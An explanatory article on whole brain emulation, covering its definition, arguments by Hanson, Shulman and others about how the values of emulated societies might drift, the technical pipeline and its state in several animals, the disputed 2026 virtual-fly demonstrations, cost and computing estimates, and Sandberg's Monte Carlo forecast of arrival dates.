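# Brain emulation as the first machine intelligence, and whether its effects on human values could be foreseen

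## What a brain emulation is and what is claimed for it

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. To make one, engineers would preserve a brain, scan it at very fine resolution, build a software model from the scan and run it. Nobody has done this for a human. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), complete maps of neurons and their connections exist only for small animals such as a roundworm and the fruit fly. A brain emulation is also called a "whole brain emulation", an "upload" or, by the economist Robin Hanson, an "em".

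The idea interests people outside neuroscience because software is easy to copy. Once a single emulated lawyer exists, anyone with enough hardware can start a thousand more and run them faster than a living brain. They can also keep a saved state, a snapshot from which identical copies can start later. Several writers think emulations could be the first machines to match human intelligence, and that their development is easier to foresee than that of other kinds of AI. If so, people living now might be able to work out how the values of an emulated society would change, and perhaps influence that change.

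### Emulation and simulation

In computing, an emulator lets one machine run programs written for another by reproducing the original machine's low-level functions. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applies the term to brains and distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behavior.

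They give a formal version. Let a system have a state x, which changes from moment to moment by a rule f under the influence of inputs I, and which yields outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X and rule F, simulates the first if the same inputs lead to the same outputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is the same as the first system's rule f once each state of one system is matched to a state of the other.

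A brain emulation probably cannot meet the strict test. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, which means that two runs from almost the same starting point drift apart, so no copy could follow the original for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An emulated woman would say something the original might have said on a given morning, but not word for word what she would have said.

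Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a large language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model can reproduce the diarist's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent a plausible answer, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. A true emulation would contain the memory itself, or would report that there was none. They count a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the original, and they treat faithfulness as a separate question, because a model with the right kind of parts can still reproduce the person inaccurately.

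An emulation can work as a human brain without reproducing any particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success has one level for a "species generic" emulation, which shows the full range of human behaviour and learning, and another for an individual emulation, which keeps most of a particular person's memories and skills and resembles that person's brain more than any other. They place above these an emulation that can do a normally human job and, in the limiting case, could pass for the original among people who know the original well. Claims about emulated workers and their values depend on reaching that level. A generic emulation might learn a trade, but it would not have the character of a particular person whom an employer or a government had reason to trust.

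Two other routes to machine intelligence do not copy any individual's brain. AI built from scratch, which includes today's large language models, comes from design and training. Brain-inspired AI, called "neuromorphic" in the literature, borrows principles or parts from neuroscience but leaves out the biological detail. The boundaries between these routes and emulation are a matter of degree. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion, summarises Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* as saying that copying a brain very closely gives an emulation, while copying only a few key insights could give an AI quite unlike a human being. A poor attempt at emulation might fall in between, humanlike at some tasks and alien in other respects.

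### Porting a program without understanding it

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, uses a comparison with software to explain why people might copy a mind before learning how to design one. A programmer can port a program, or move it to a new kind of computer, without understanding the program, provided she understands the language it was written in. To port a tax program, she has to know what each instruction does, but not tax law or why the original programmers put the instructions in that order. She would need to know both to write a new tax program, which Hanson likens to building AI from scratch.

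In the brain, the "language" is the behaviour of small units such as synapses, single cells or clusters of cells. Researchers would need a good enough model of how each kind of unit changes its state in response to the units around it. They would then take a real brain apart, record every unit's state and connections, and have a computer apply the model to all the units together. They need a connectome, the complete map of the neurons in a brain and the synapses between them. They also need the update rules, which determine how the state of each neuron and synapse changes from moment to moment, including the lasting changes by which a brain learns. A computer could not run an emulation from a connectome alone, because a connectome shows only how the neurons are connected.

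Emulating a brain differs from porting software because people invented programming languages and wrote manuals for them, whereas the behaviour of neurons has to be learned from experiment. Engineers also built computers so that the logic does not depend on the exact currents underneath. Sandberg and Bostrom call this property scale separation and regard it as an open question whether the brain has it at any useful level. If it doesn't, they say, emulation is infeasible. Hanson expects such a level to exist because brain states are stable against small disturbances, but Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons could influence a sensory decision. Porting reduces how much the builders need to understand about brain function, but Sandberg and Bostrom think they will still need some understanding, if only to know which data matter and how to test the result.

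It also settles where an emulation's values come from, at least at the start. A ported program keeps its old faults along with its functions, and an emulation would begin with whatever the scanned person cared about. Its makers could not easily change this, since they would not know where in the model to look. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with the researcher Carl Shulman, likens the brain to "spaghetti code", programmers' slang for software so tangled that any edit is risky. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with a human breadth of ability.)

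Philosophers dispute whether an emulation would be conscious, but the argument about values depends only on how it behaves. Shulman (2010) points out in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that emulations similar enough in function could replace human workers whether or not they have mental states.

### How the idea developed

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early and vivid account of brain emulation in his book *Mind Children* (1988). In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book, he imagines a robot surgeon that models the top layer of a conscious patient's brain, lets the patient try out the model by pressing a button, cuts away the tissue and moves down to the next layer. The transferred mind can then copy itself and think a thousand times faster. Moravec already expected such minds to change. He reasoned that someone living at that speed would soon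 be bored, and that one of the first things they would alter in their own program is when boredom sets in.

Those are changes that people make to themselves on purpose. Hanson's essay, published in the magazine *Extropy* in March 1994, considered the population rather than the single traveller, and asked which sort of person would be copied most once copying was cheap. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's roadmap followed in 2008, after a workshop in Oxford in May 2007 where specialists in scanning, computing and neurobiology discussed what would be needed to make emulation feasible. Shulman returned to the evolutionary question in an Oxford seminar in January 2010, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, and in a paper that year on superorganisms, his term for groups of related emulations whose members accept deletion for the group's shared aims.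 Hanson expanded his scenario into a book, *The Age of Em*, in 2016. In September 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed technical progress since the roadmap; they estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on the goals of brain emulation.

Technical writing on brain emulation has stayed separate from writing on its social effects. The Oxford workshop deliberately left out social and economic consequences, and the 2025 report does the same with ethical and social questions. Hanson and Shulman mostly assume a working emulation and reason about what would follow.

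### Values and value drift

Hanson uses "values" to mean "all preferences, desires, moral convictions, etc." Value change is any shift in what the people who shape the future care about, whatever its cause. Value drift is value change that nobody chose, whether it is random or something pushes it in one direction.

A nurse might take a management post for two years to pay off a debt, planning to return to the ward. Ten years later she cares about budgets and promotion and no longer wants to go back, though she never decided to change what she cares about. Values can also shift through selection. If the hospital promotes only nurses who like budgets, the values of its managers as a group will shift even if no individual manager changes. Similarly, if emulations with certain traits are copied more, those traits become more common. A copy family, meaning all the emulations descended from one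 scanned person, could grow from one member to millions this way without any member's values changing.

### The five claims

The hope that people could foresee and manage such changes rests on a chain of claims:

1. Emulations arrive before any other machine with human-level intelligence.
2. The technology follows a predictable path.
3. Forecasters can work out its social consequences in advance.
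4. They can therefore anticipate how values will change.
5. People can manage the changes that they anticipate.

None of the works introduced so far makes all five claims. Salamon's talk comes closest, though she says she is unsure of the first. The contributors also make different assumptions about the future. In his blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson reads Shulman's paper as an auxiliary argument for the view that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. He had recently debated that view with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the institute that published the paper. Each claim could be false even if the others were true, so each needs its own evidence.

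Hanson claims that emulations will come first, but he hedges the claim. He argues that designing intelligence from scratch may be one of the hardest tasks there is, in which case computers as powerful as a brain could arrive long before anyone can program them to think. He calls the scenario "rather likely" and adds that many AI researchers disagree with his view of the difficulty. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom writes that emulation needs very sophisticated technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough", which suggests a predictable path. Yet he expects the research to spill over into brain-inspired AI before it produces even a distorted human mind. If Bostrom is right, Hanson's reasoning about an emulated society could be sound and still describe a world that never comes about.

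Emulation is said to be predictable because of the kind of problem it is. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that it has a well-defined goal, apparently reachable by extrapolating current technology, whereas they saw no clear way to measure how far AI had left to go. Even steady progress can end in a surprise, however. One participant in the reading group compared emulation to picking the lock on a store of advanced machinery, where years of better lockpicks give you none of the machinery and then you have all of it. How much warning people get depends on whether scanning, modelling or computing power is ready last. An abrupt arrival would upset forecasts of the date but not forecasts of the social effects, which start from the day copying becomes profitable, whenever that is.

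Hanson is confident about the social consequences because he expects such a large change. He argues that if skilled workers could be copied cheaply, the population would grow rapidly and wages would fall, more or less regardless of what happened beforehand. His forecast ends when AI built from scratch becomes competitive or people learn to redesign minds substantially. It could fail earlier if a government banned copying. Even then, some value change would be foreseeable, because Moravec's prediction about boredom depends only on the machine's speed, not on economics.

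Hanson makes a partial forecast of values. He expects selection to favour people who will work for little, who find life worth living even when it is hard, and who regard the loss of a recent copy much as others regard a forgotten evening. All these attitudes affect who gets copied. But his definition of values also includes moral convictions, and two copy families could be equally productive while disagreeing about cruelty or religion. A forecaster might therefore predict wages correctly and miss much of what people would most want to know. Changes in values might still be manageable without a forecast. Shulman describes replacing each working copy, after a short time, with a fresh one from the same saved state, which would stop drift whatever its direction.

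Shulman and Salamon offer reasons to hope that the changes could be managed. Shulman proposes carefully selecting, testing and cultivating the first emulations, so that those who later gain power begin with decent characters. Salamon argues that emulations are "relatively known quantities" compared with other AI, which would let people prepare more of the safety measures in advance. She adds that if a developer were four years ahead of its rivals and ran emulated researchers a thousand times faster than life, the researchers would experience four thousand years in which to be careful. But even people who foresee the changes may be unable to prevent them. Shulman warns that competition could force everyone to adopt modifications that raise output at the risk of altering values, and Hanson thinks that without world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only delay emulation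 until some other country developed it.

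## How a brain would be emulated, and how far the work has come

Copying a brain would take far more laboratory work than the comparison with porting software suggests. A team would have to preserve the tissue, slice or expand it, image it, trace the wiring, give every cell and synapse a mathematical model, and connect the result to a body or a virtual world. Each step can use only the information that earlier steps preserved, so if the laboratory did not stain for a certain molecule, nobody can recover it from the images later.

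### Preserving, cutting and imaging the tissue

The first step is chemical fixation, which holds the structure of a dead brain in place so that the laboratory can take months or years over the later steps. Fixed tissue has no activity, so any recording of the living brain must come before fixation. Fixation and handling can also distort the tissue, a problem that Zanichelli and colleagues raise about the first connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans*.

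The images must then show individual synapses, which requires detail of roughly 10 to 20 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Ordinary light microscopes cannot resolve anything much smaller than 200 nanometres. Electron microscopes can, and nearly all existing synapse-level maps come from them. A machine cuts the brain into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, and a microscope images each section with a beam of electrons. The resulting stack of grey images shows the cells' shapes and contacts but very little of their chemistry. A modeller cannot tell from the images which receptors a synapse contains or which ion channels (pores that let electric charge through the cell's outer membrane) a neuron has, although both affect how the cell responds.

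Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead. Technicians infuse it with a polymer that swells, like the absorbent material in nappies, and stretches the tissue to as much as twenty times its original width. A light microscope can then resolve synapses. Fluorescent labels can mark particular proteins in the same tissue, so the images show some of the chemistry that electron microscopy misses. But tissue that grows twentyfold in each direction has 8,000 times the volume, and the microscope has to image all of it. Labels also have trouble getting through a roundworm's tough outer skin. Laboratories have imaged mouse cortex this way at about 20 nanometres. They have also imaged whole mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes can, but at lower resolution.

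Electron microscopy therefore has the better track record, but expansion microscopy looks more promising for large brains. Its chemical labels may matter more than its price, because nobody can record all the cells of a living human brain, and modellers would have to infer how most of them behave from their structure and molecules.

### Tracing the wiring

Next, software follows each neuron from image to image and marks its synapses. It may mistakenly split one neuron into several pieces or merge two into one, and people correct these errors by scrolling through the images. Schons, the doctor who led the 2025 report, estimates in the essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that correcting them takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches.

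A recent project supports the figure for the fly. In September 2026 the journal *Cell* published a map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons. According to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), a Chinese news article, the proofreading took 44 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an hour per neuron.

Two inventions could remove much of this labour. PATHFINDER, a program from Google Research, was trained on thousands of verified neuron reconstructions and rejects joins that would produce an implausible neuron. Schons says it cuts human proofreading about eightyfold. The nonprofit E11 Bio gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which antibodies stain in a distinct colour, so that software can match the pieces of a cell even across a gap. Many of the experts he consulted expect automation to solve proofreading soon, though neither method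 has yet been proven on a whole mammalian brain.

### Giving each cell its behaviour

To run a connectome, modellers give each neuron an equation for how it responds to its inputs. The simplest model in common use, the point neuron, treats the cell as a single unit that adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. More detailed models divide the cell into compartments and calculate how charge flows through its ion channels. By Schons's count, even a simple digital neuron has between 100 and 10,000 adjustable numbers, and modellers have to find the right value for each.

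Those values should be measured in living cells, which is the weakest step in the pipeline. Neurons signal mostly by spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method has yet recorded single spikes from individual neurons across a whole brain in any organism, even if "whole" means only 90% of the neurons. Calcium imaging, which makes active neurons glow, covers the most cells but usually takes between 1 and 30 images a second, too few to separate the spikes. Electrodes record every spike, but only from hundreds to a few thousand cells at a time. Voltage imaging could eventually offer both speed and coverage. One team used it to follow 25,000 to 33,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish, up to a third of the brain, at more than 200 images a second, though the team has presented data from only one fish. In mammals, physical limits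 will probably prevent whole-brain recording of single neurons and spikes for the foreseeable future.

Modellers would need fewer recordings if they could work out a cell's behaviour from its structure. The evidence so far is mixed. In the roundworm, researchers activated neurons in the head with light and measured how the signal spread between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signal often took a different path from the one expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Results from a 2024 model of the fruit fly brain are more encouraging. The model used only the wiring and each cell's likely transmitter, and it predicted reasonably well which neurons respond when a fly tastes sugar. But Schons points out that its makers silenced most of the virtual brain so that it would not interfere with the feeding response.

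### What researchers have achieved in each animal

The table gives the state of the art in the five species that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed. The entry on mouse models comes from Schons.

| Organism and neurons | Wiring | Recorded activity | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, about 300 | About ten complete connectomes, each from a different animal | About half the neurons, for minutes at a time | 136 neurons steering a simulated body towards a chemical |
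| Larval zebrafish, about 100,000 | Several whole brains imaged at synaptic resolution, proofreading unfinished | About 80% of the brain, at roughly one image a second | Single circuits, including one that holds a swimming robot in place in moving water |
| Fruit fly, about 140,000 in the brain | Complete for a female brain and for a male brain and nerve cord | Nearly the whole brain by volume, without separating all the cells | Whole brain with simplified neurons, tested on feeding and grooming |
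| Mouse, about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | Up to a million neurons in the cortex | Regions only, such as 50,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human, about 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, with 104 neurons fully proofread | Very small areas, in patients | Human-sized networks with largely guessed wiring |

Biologists have had the worm's connectome since 1986, but nobody has yet built a faithful working model of the worm. Schons blames the lack of recordings. A crawling worm swings its head almost twice its own width every second and twists into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. That explains why the worm has been difficult, but it gives little reason for optimism about mammals, whose brains are even harder to record in full.

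In one study, researchers trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict a worm's brain activity about 20 time steps ahead, or less than half a minute. The way accuracy rose with the amount of data suggests that predicting 180 steps ahead would require recordings from about 8,400 worms. The networks learned statistical patterns without any data on the brain's wiring, so a model built on a connectome might need fewer recordings.

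The larval zebrafish may provide a better test. A group from Harvard, Google Research and the Janelia research campus recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one fish as it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, then imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. Such matched data are extremely rare. Researchers can use them to fit a model to an individual's wiring and check it against that individual's activity. Any emulation of a particular person would have to pass the same kind of test. Schons expected the connectome to be finished in 2026.

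### The embodied flies of 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats, shown alongside a picture of its flickering brain. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company planned to do the same for a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

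The company's own technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Engineers joined the 2024 brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the software activates the matching sensory neurons and runs the brain model, about 140,000 point neurons, for 15 milliseconds. It then reads the activity of a handful of descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the body, and turns it into commands such as "go forward" or "turn". Separate controllers, already trained to imitate the movements of real flies, move the legs. The engineers chose by hand how strongly a given neuron should affect, for example, turning speed. They describe the activity in the visual system as "somewhat decorative", because it hardly affects what the fly does.

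So the brain model selects among behaviours that the body can already perform. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could replace the whole connectome and produce much the same video by making the fly groom when there is dust, feed when there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Eon also left out the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. That omission now looks more serious. In June 2026 a group of American laboratories published a joint map of brain and cord in *Nature*, Finch reports in *Scientists mapped a fruit fly's 160,000 neurons*. The main finding, according to the preprint *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, is that most of the influence on motor neurons comes from sensory neurons in the same part of the body. Much of the control of a leg therefore lies outside the brain that Eon modelled.

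Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, answered with an experiment, described in *The digital sphinx*. Her team connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body through an artificial network, which they trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The fly walked, although worms have no legs. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the fly might also walk if any random network were connected to its body in this way.

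The experiment gives good reason for caution about trained models, but it does not show how Eon's fly works. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, whereas the company describes hand-set links and controllers trained by imitation. Referees for the journal eLife agreed with Brunton's criticism of the uploading claim but found gaps in her paper. One wanted her team to repeat the test with a shuffled or random connectome. Others noted that a worm's nervous system generates its own rhythms, which the training might have used to produce walking.

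Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded to The Transmitter that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly". Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon and heads the Brain Preservation Foundation, said publicly that he had advised against using the word "uploaded" without very good evidence. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Hanson, another adviser, reposted the comment. Shiu also co-authored the 2025 report, whose web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), discloses that he holds shares in Eon.

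The same thing happened in September, when the map of the male fly came out. Within days, a graduate student using the AI model GPT-6 Astra had a virtual fly moving through the air in the game Minecraft, and another programmer had one playing the rhythm game Beat Saber. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked for the code behind such demonstrations. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports that most of those he could check did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly acknowledged that it had learned only one track and made little use of what it saw.

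A video of plausible behaviour is thus weak evidence of emulation. A better test would be to switch the same neurons on or off in the model and in a living fly, then compare the results. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend tests of this kind, but the field has not yet agreed on a standard for them.

### What it would cost to map a human brain

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would cost 200 to 300 million dollars for imaging and 7 to 21 billion dollars for human proofreading, according to Schons. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years, and the whole project might take 17 years.

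A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. By volume the difference is greater, somewhere between 2,200 and 3,600 times on the measurements in the report's web edition. Imaging costs should follow volume, and proofreading costs should follow the number of neurons at the very least. Simple multiplication gives these totals:

| | Mouse | Human, scaled up |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging by electron microscope | $200–300 million | $0.4–1.1 trillion |
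| Proofreading by hand | $7–21 billion | $9–26 trillion |
| Proofreading after an eightyfold saving | $90–260 million | $110–320 billion |

The imaging would also occupy electron microscopes for at least 220,000 machine-years. Even 20,000 of them would need more than a decade.

Some of these inputs are uncertain. Schons also estimates that proofreading a rodent neuron costs about $1,000, which would come to $70 billion for a mouse, more than three times Wellcome's upper figure. But if software does most of the proofreading, an error in the price of human labour matters less, and imaging becomes the larger expense. Cheaper expansion microscopy would then reduce the total cost the most.

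Schons assumes that software will do nearly all the proofreading and that microscopes and storage will cost what they do now. He estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and, multiplying by a thousand, that a first human one would cost about a hundred billion. Later human connectomes would cost tens of billions each, since the microscopes would already be there. Yet he also budgets only tens of billions for the first complete human emulation, including modelling. He allows for a tenfold error, and his figures for the first human connectome and the first emulation agree only if prices keep falling. The cost per neuron has already fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on small animals. It would have to fall to about one cent to map a human brain for a billion dollars.

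In the first edition of the report, Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that the images of a human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). The web edition halves that, possibly because they now allow one byte rather than two for each point in the image. The lower figure for the mouse matches Wellcome's 500 petabytes. Compression can shrink such data by a factor of up to 128.

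### Computing power and memory

According to the web edition, emulating a human brain in real time would take about 10 exaflops, or 10¹⁹ operations a second, and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. The report's more detailed case, with five compartments per neuron, would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 6.7 × 10¹³ ordinary 32-bit operations a second and has 80 gigabytes of memory. The more detailed case would therefore need about 210,000 of these chips for the arithmetic, while 12,500 to 37,500 would hold 1 to 3 petabytes of data.

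Schons estimates that emulating a human brain with the simplest possible neurons would take about 20,000 chips. For a total of 10 exaflops, each chip would have to perform 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Chips reach such speeds on the dense, regular arithmetic of AI models, but may not on the scattered signals of a brain. He adds that even this machine would run slowly, because its chips would spend most of their time moving data.

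The number of operations needed is uncertain. In the first edition, Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that a mouse brain would need about 0.1 petaflops, a petaflop being a thousandth of an exaflop. The web edition raised that to 5 to 10 petaflops, 50 to 100 times as much, but kept the memory estimate at 1 to 2 terabytes. Memory is therefore a more reliable guide to the size of the machine, and they identify it, together with the speed of the links between chips, as the main hardware bottleneck.

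In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, which is far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. They showed that a computer can handle a network of that size, but the network did not reproduce the scanned brain.

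A faster computer would not have supplied the missing wiring data. Schons notes that a chip from the 1980s could already run about 2,000 simple neurons, several times as many as a worm has, yet there is still no good model of the worm. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), the report's short summary, lists the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

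### Why the update rules are the hardest part

Most of the models described so far hold their synapses fixed. Signals pass through the network without changing it, so it cannot learn. Eon Systems lists learning among the things its fly largely lacks. An emulated accountant with fixed synapses might answer questions from what she knew on the day of the scan, and perhaps follow a conversation for a minute or two, but she could not remember a new client's name the next morning.

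Writers on emulation disagree about whether a model must be able to learn to count as an emulation. The web edition sets out a "minimal brain emulation", which needs nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, a variety of cell types and realistic timing, but not learning. Schons argues that any viable emulation must include changes in the wiring due to activity. Schons's standard is the relevant one for an emulated worker, since hardly any job can be done for long without learning.

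A brain changes on several timescales at once. Some synapses strengthen or weaken for less than a second, others for hours, and over days or weeks neurons grow new connections and lose old ones. The slower changes depend on more of the cell's chemistry. For example, larval zebrafish gradually stop fleeing from a repeated harmless stimulus, and the lasting form of this learning requires new proteins. An emulation that modeled these changes from electrical activity alone would miss part of their cause.

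To discover the rules by which experience changes synapses, a researcher would like to see the same synapses before and after an experience. But the methods that show every synapse work only on dead tissue, so each brain yields one snapshot. Comparing two animals does not solve the problem, because as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. It would be hard to pick out the few that changed because one worm had learned something. Microscopes can follow activity in a living animal, but the longest recordings in any species cover less than a hundredth of its life. Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial data on plasticity, the capacity of synapses to change, in larval zebrafish.

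Errors in the rules would also be hard to notice. A model with a correct wiring diagram but slightly wrong update rules could pass every test lasting a few minutes, then drift away from the original over weeks as the mistakes accumulated. By then, its values as well as its memories might differ from those of the scanned person. Testers would need to compare how the emulation and a living brain learn over long periods, but a destructive scan leaves no living original.

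If the rules depend mainly on the type of cell, scientists could work them out once, from many animals and from neurons grown in a dish, and apply them to every later scan. The person's own history would come from the wiring. Individual differences in brain chemistry might still matter, but nobody knows how much. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains and therefore to be generic. His estimates for a human emulation do not cover a copy of a specific person with their memories and personality.

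## How well the arrival of emulation can be forecast

People who call brain emulation predictable may mean that observers can see how far the work has come and what remains to be done, that someone can estimate the date of the first human emulation, or that people can know in advance whether it will arrive gradually or suddenly. A forecaster could succeed at one of these and fail at the others, much as geologists can watch a volcano swell for years without knowing when it will erupt or how violently. For anyone hoping to manage the effects on values, how emulation arrives may matter more than when. A government that knew emulation would spread over twenty years could prepare without knowing when the spread would begin.

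### Whether the milestones are visible

Bostrom remarked in The Conversation that emulation needs no theoretical breakthrough. This is mainly a claim about milestones, because if the remaining work is to improve known tools, observers can track progress by measuring those tools. In his book, he names three technologies that emulation requires: scanning, translation of the images into a model, and hardware to run it. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, he thought steady progress could produce all three by very roughly the middle of the century.

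Progress in brain mapping and computing is easy to measure by the cost of mapping a neuron and the number of operations a dollar buys. Translation is harder to measure because it depends on knowing how cells behave, but some of its progress can be quantified. In the 1980s, Schons writes, electrodes could sample about five cells 200 times a second, or a thousand data points a second. Microscopes can now follow a million cells at about 20 images a second, or 20 million data points a second. Recording a whole mouse brain 200 times a second would produce 14 billion data points a second.

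The growth in neural recording rates does not necessarily give a reliable date. On Schons's figures, the rate has doubled about every 2.8 years, and at that pace it would reach the level needed for a mouse in the early 2050s. But Schons also describes the growth as a thousandfold over 40 years and rounds today's rate down to a million points a second, which would put the date around 2080. The trend is also not certain to continue. Light penetrates only about three quarters of a millimetre into brain tissue, according to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025). *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) estimates that whole-brain recording in mice will arrive late this century, "if at all".

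The update rules have no such measure of progress. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo from 2026, describes how researchers could find them by growing neurons in a dish, stimulating them, and then destroying them at set times to read out their chemical state. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements researchers would need, so nobody can say what fraction of the work they have done. Bostrom's remark therefore seems fair for scanning, computing, and the fast electrical signals that neuroscientists have modelled for decades, but it is much less secure for learning.

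### Sandberg's model of the date

The most explicit attempt to estimate a date comes from Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. A Monte Carlo model replaces each unknown quantity with a random draw from a range of plausible values, calculates the result, and repeats the process many times. The spread of results then shows how much the uncertainty in the inputs matters. Each run of Sandberg's model goes through these steps:

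1. It picks the level of detail at which a brain must be modelled. The draws centre on detailed electrophysiology, meaning the electrical behaviour of neurons and their parts, and usually fall within about one level of it on the 2008 roadmap's scale. The level determines how much computing power an emulation needs.
2. It picks a budget for the computer, from $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold step equally likely.
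3. It fits an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, to a random resample of historical data on computing power per dollar. Where the curve shows the budget buying enough power, the hardware is ready.
4. It picks a year within the next 30 for the start of serious research on scanning whole brains.
5. It adds the time needed to develop the scanner, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10. Negative draws become positive.
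6. It adds the time needed to learn how to turn a scan into a working model, counted from the same starting year. This draw has a standard deviation of 30 years.
7. It takes the latest of the three dates, for hardware, scanning and neuroscience, as the date of the first emulation.

For example, in one run, research might start in 2030, with scanning taking 12 years and neuroscience 25. Scanning would be ready in 2042 and neuroscience in 2055. If the budget could not buy enough computing power until 2061, emulation would arrive in 2061. If neuroscience took 40 years instead, emulation would arrive in 2070, nine years after adequate computers became affordable.

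Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times. Among the runs that succeeded, half produced an emulation before 2064, and the middle half fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% came before 2040. The 2064 date comes from version 1.2 of Sandberg's 2014 paper, though it is sometimes credited to the 2008 roadmap. Earlier versions used an older set of computing data, which gives a median of 2059.

The 2064 median leaves out the fifth of all runs in which computers never became powerful enough. Counting those runs as failures would move the date by which emulation has a 50% chance of arriving to somewhere between 2064 and 2080. With the older data, 51% of runs fail, so the chance never reaches 50%.

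Sandberg also tried a pure exponential trend, in which computing power never levels off:

| Computing trend | Median date | Middle half of successful runs | Runs that never succeed | Input that most often comes last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped, main data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% | Hardware (56%) |
| S-shaped, older data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% | Neuroscience (51%) |
| Exponential, main data | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None | Hardware |

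The exponential gives a later date because it follows the slower long-run trend and misses the acceleration after 2000. Of the assumptions Sandberg varied, the shape of this curve has by far the largest effect, moving the median by 51 years. But all three versions vary only the assumptions about computing and keep the same guess about neuroscience, which he calls the hardest part to estimate. He argues that researchers cannot know which past projects to compare the neuroscience with until they have learned what kind of problem it is, and by then the comparison is too late to help.

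The model also places no limit on the money for scanning, an omission that looks more serious now. Schons's figure of $100 billion for a first human connectome is a hundred times the largest computing budget in the model. The 2026 memo puts the scanning equipment at perhaps $4 billion, if engineers can combine the fastest existing microscopes with the best methods of preparing tissue. A project could have adequate computers and cell models and still wait years for someone to pay for the scan.

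The estimated start date of serious research also needs updating. Sandberg counted research as serious once it moved from small exploratory scans to industrial scanning of whole brains, which nobody has begun for humans. Schons reports that the US National Institutes of Health aims to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033. If every year from 2014 to 2044 was originally equally likely, the average start date was 2029. Ruling out the years up to 2026 moves it to 2035, which delays the forecast dates for scanning and neuroscience by about six years but leaves the hardware date unchanged.

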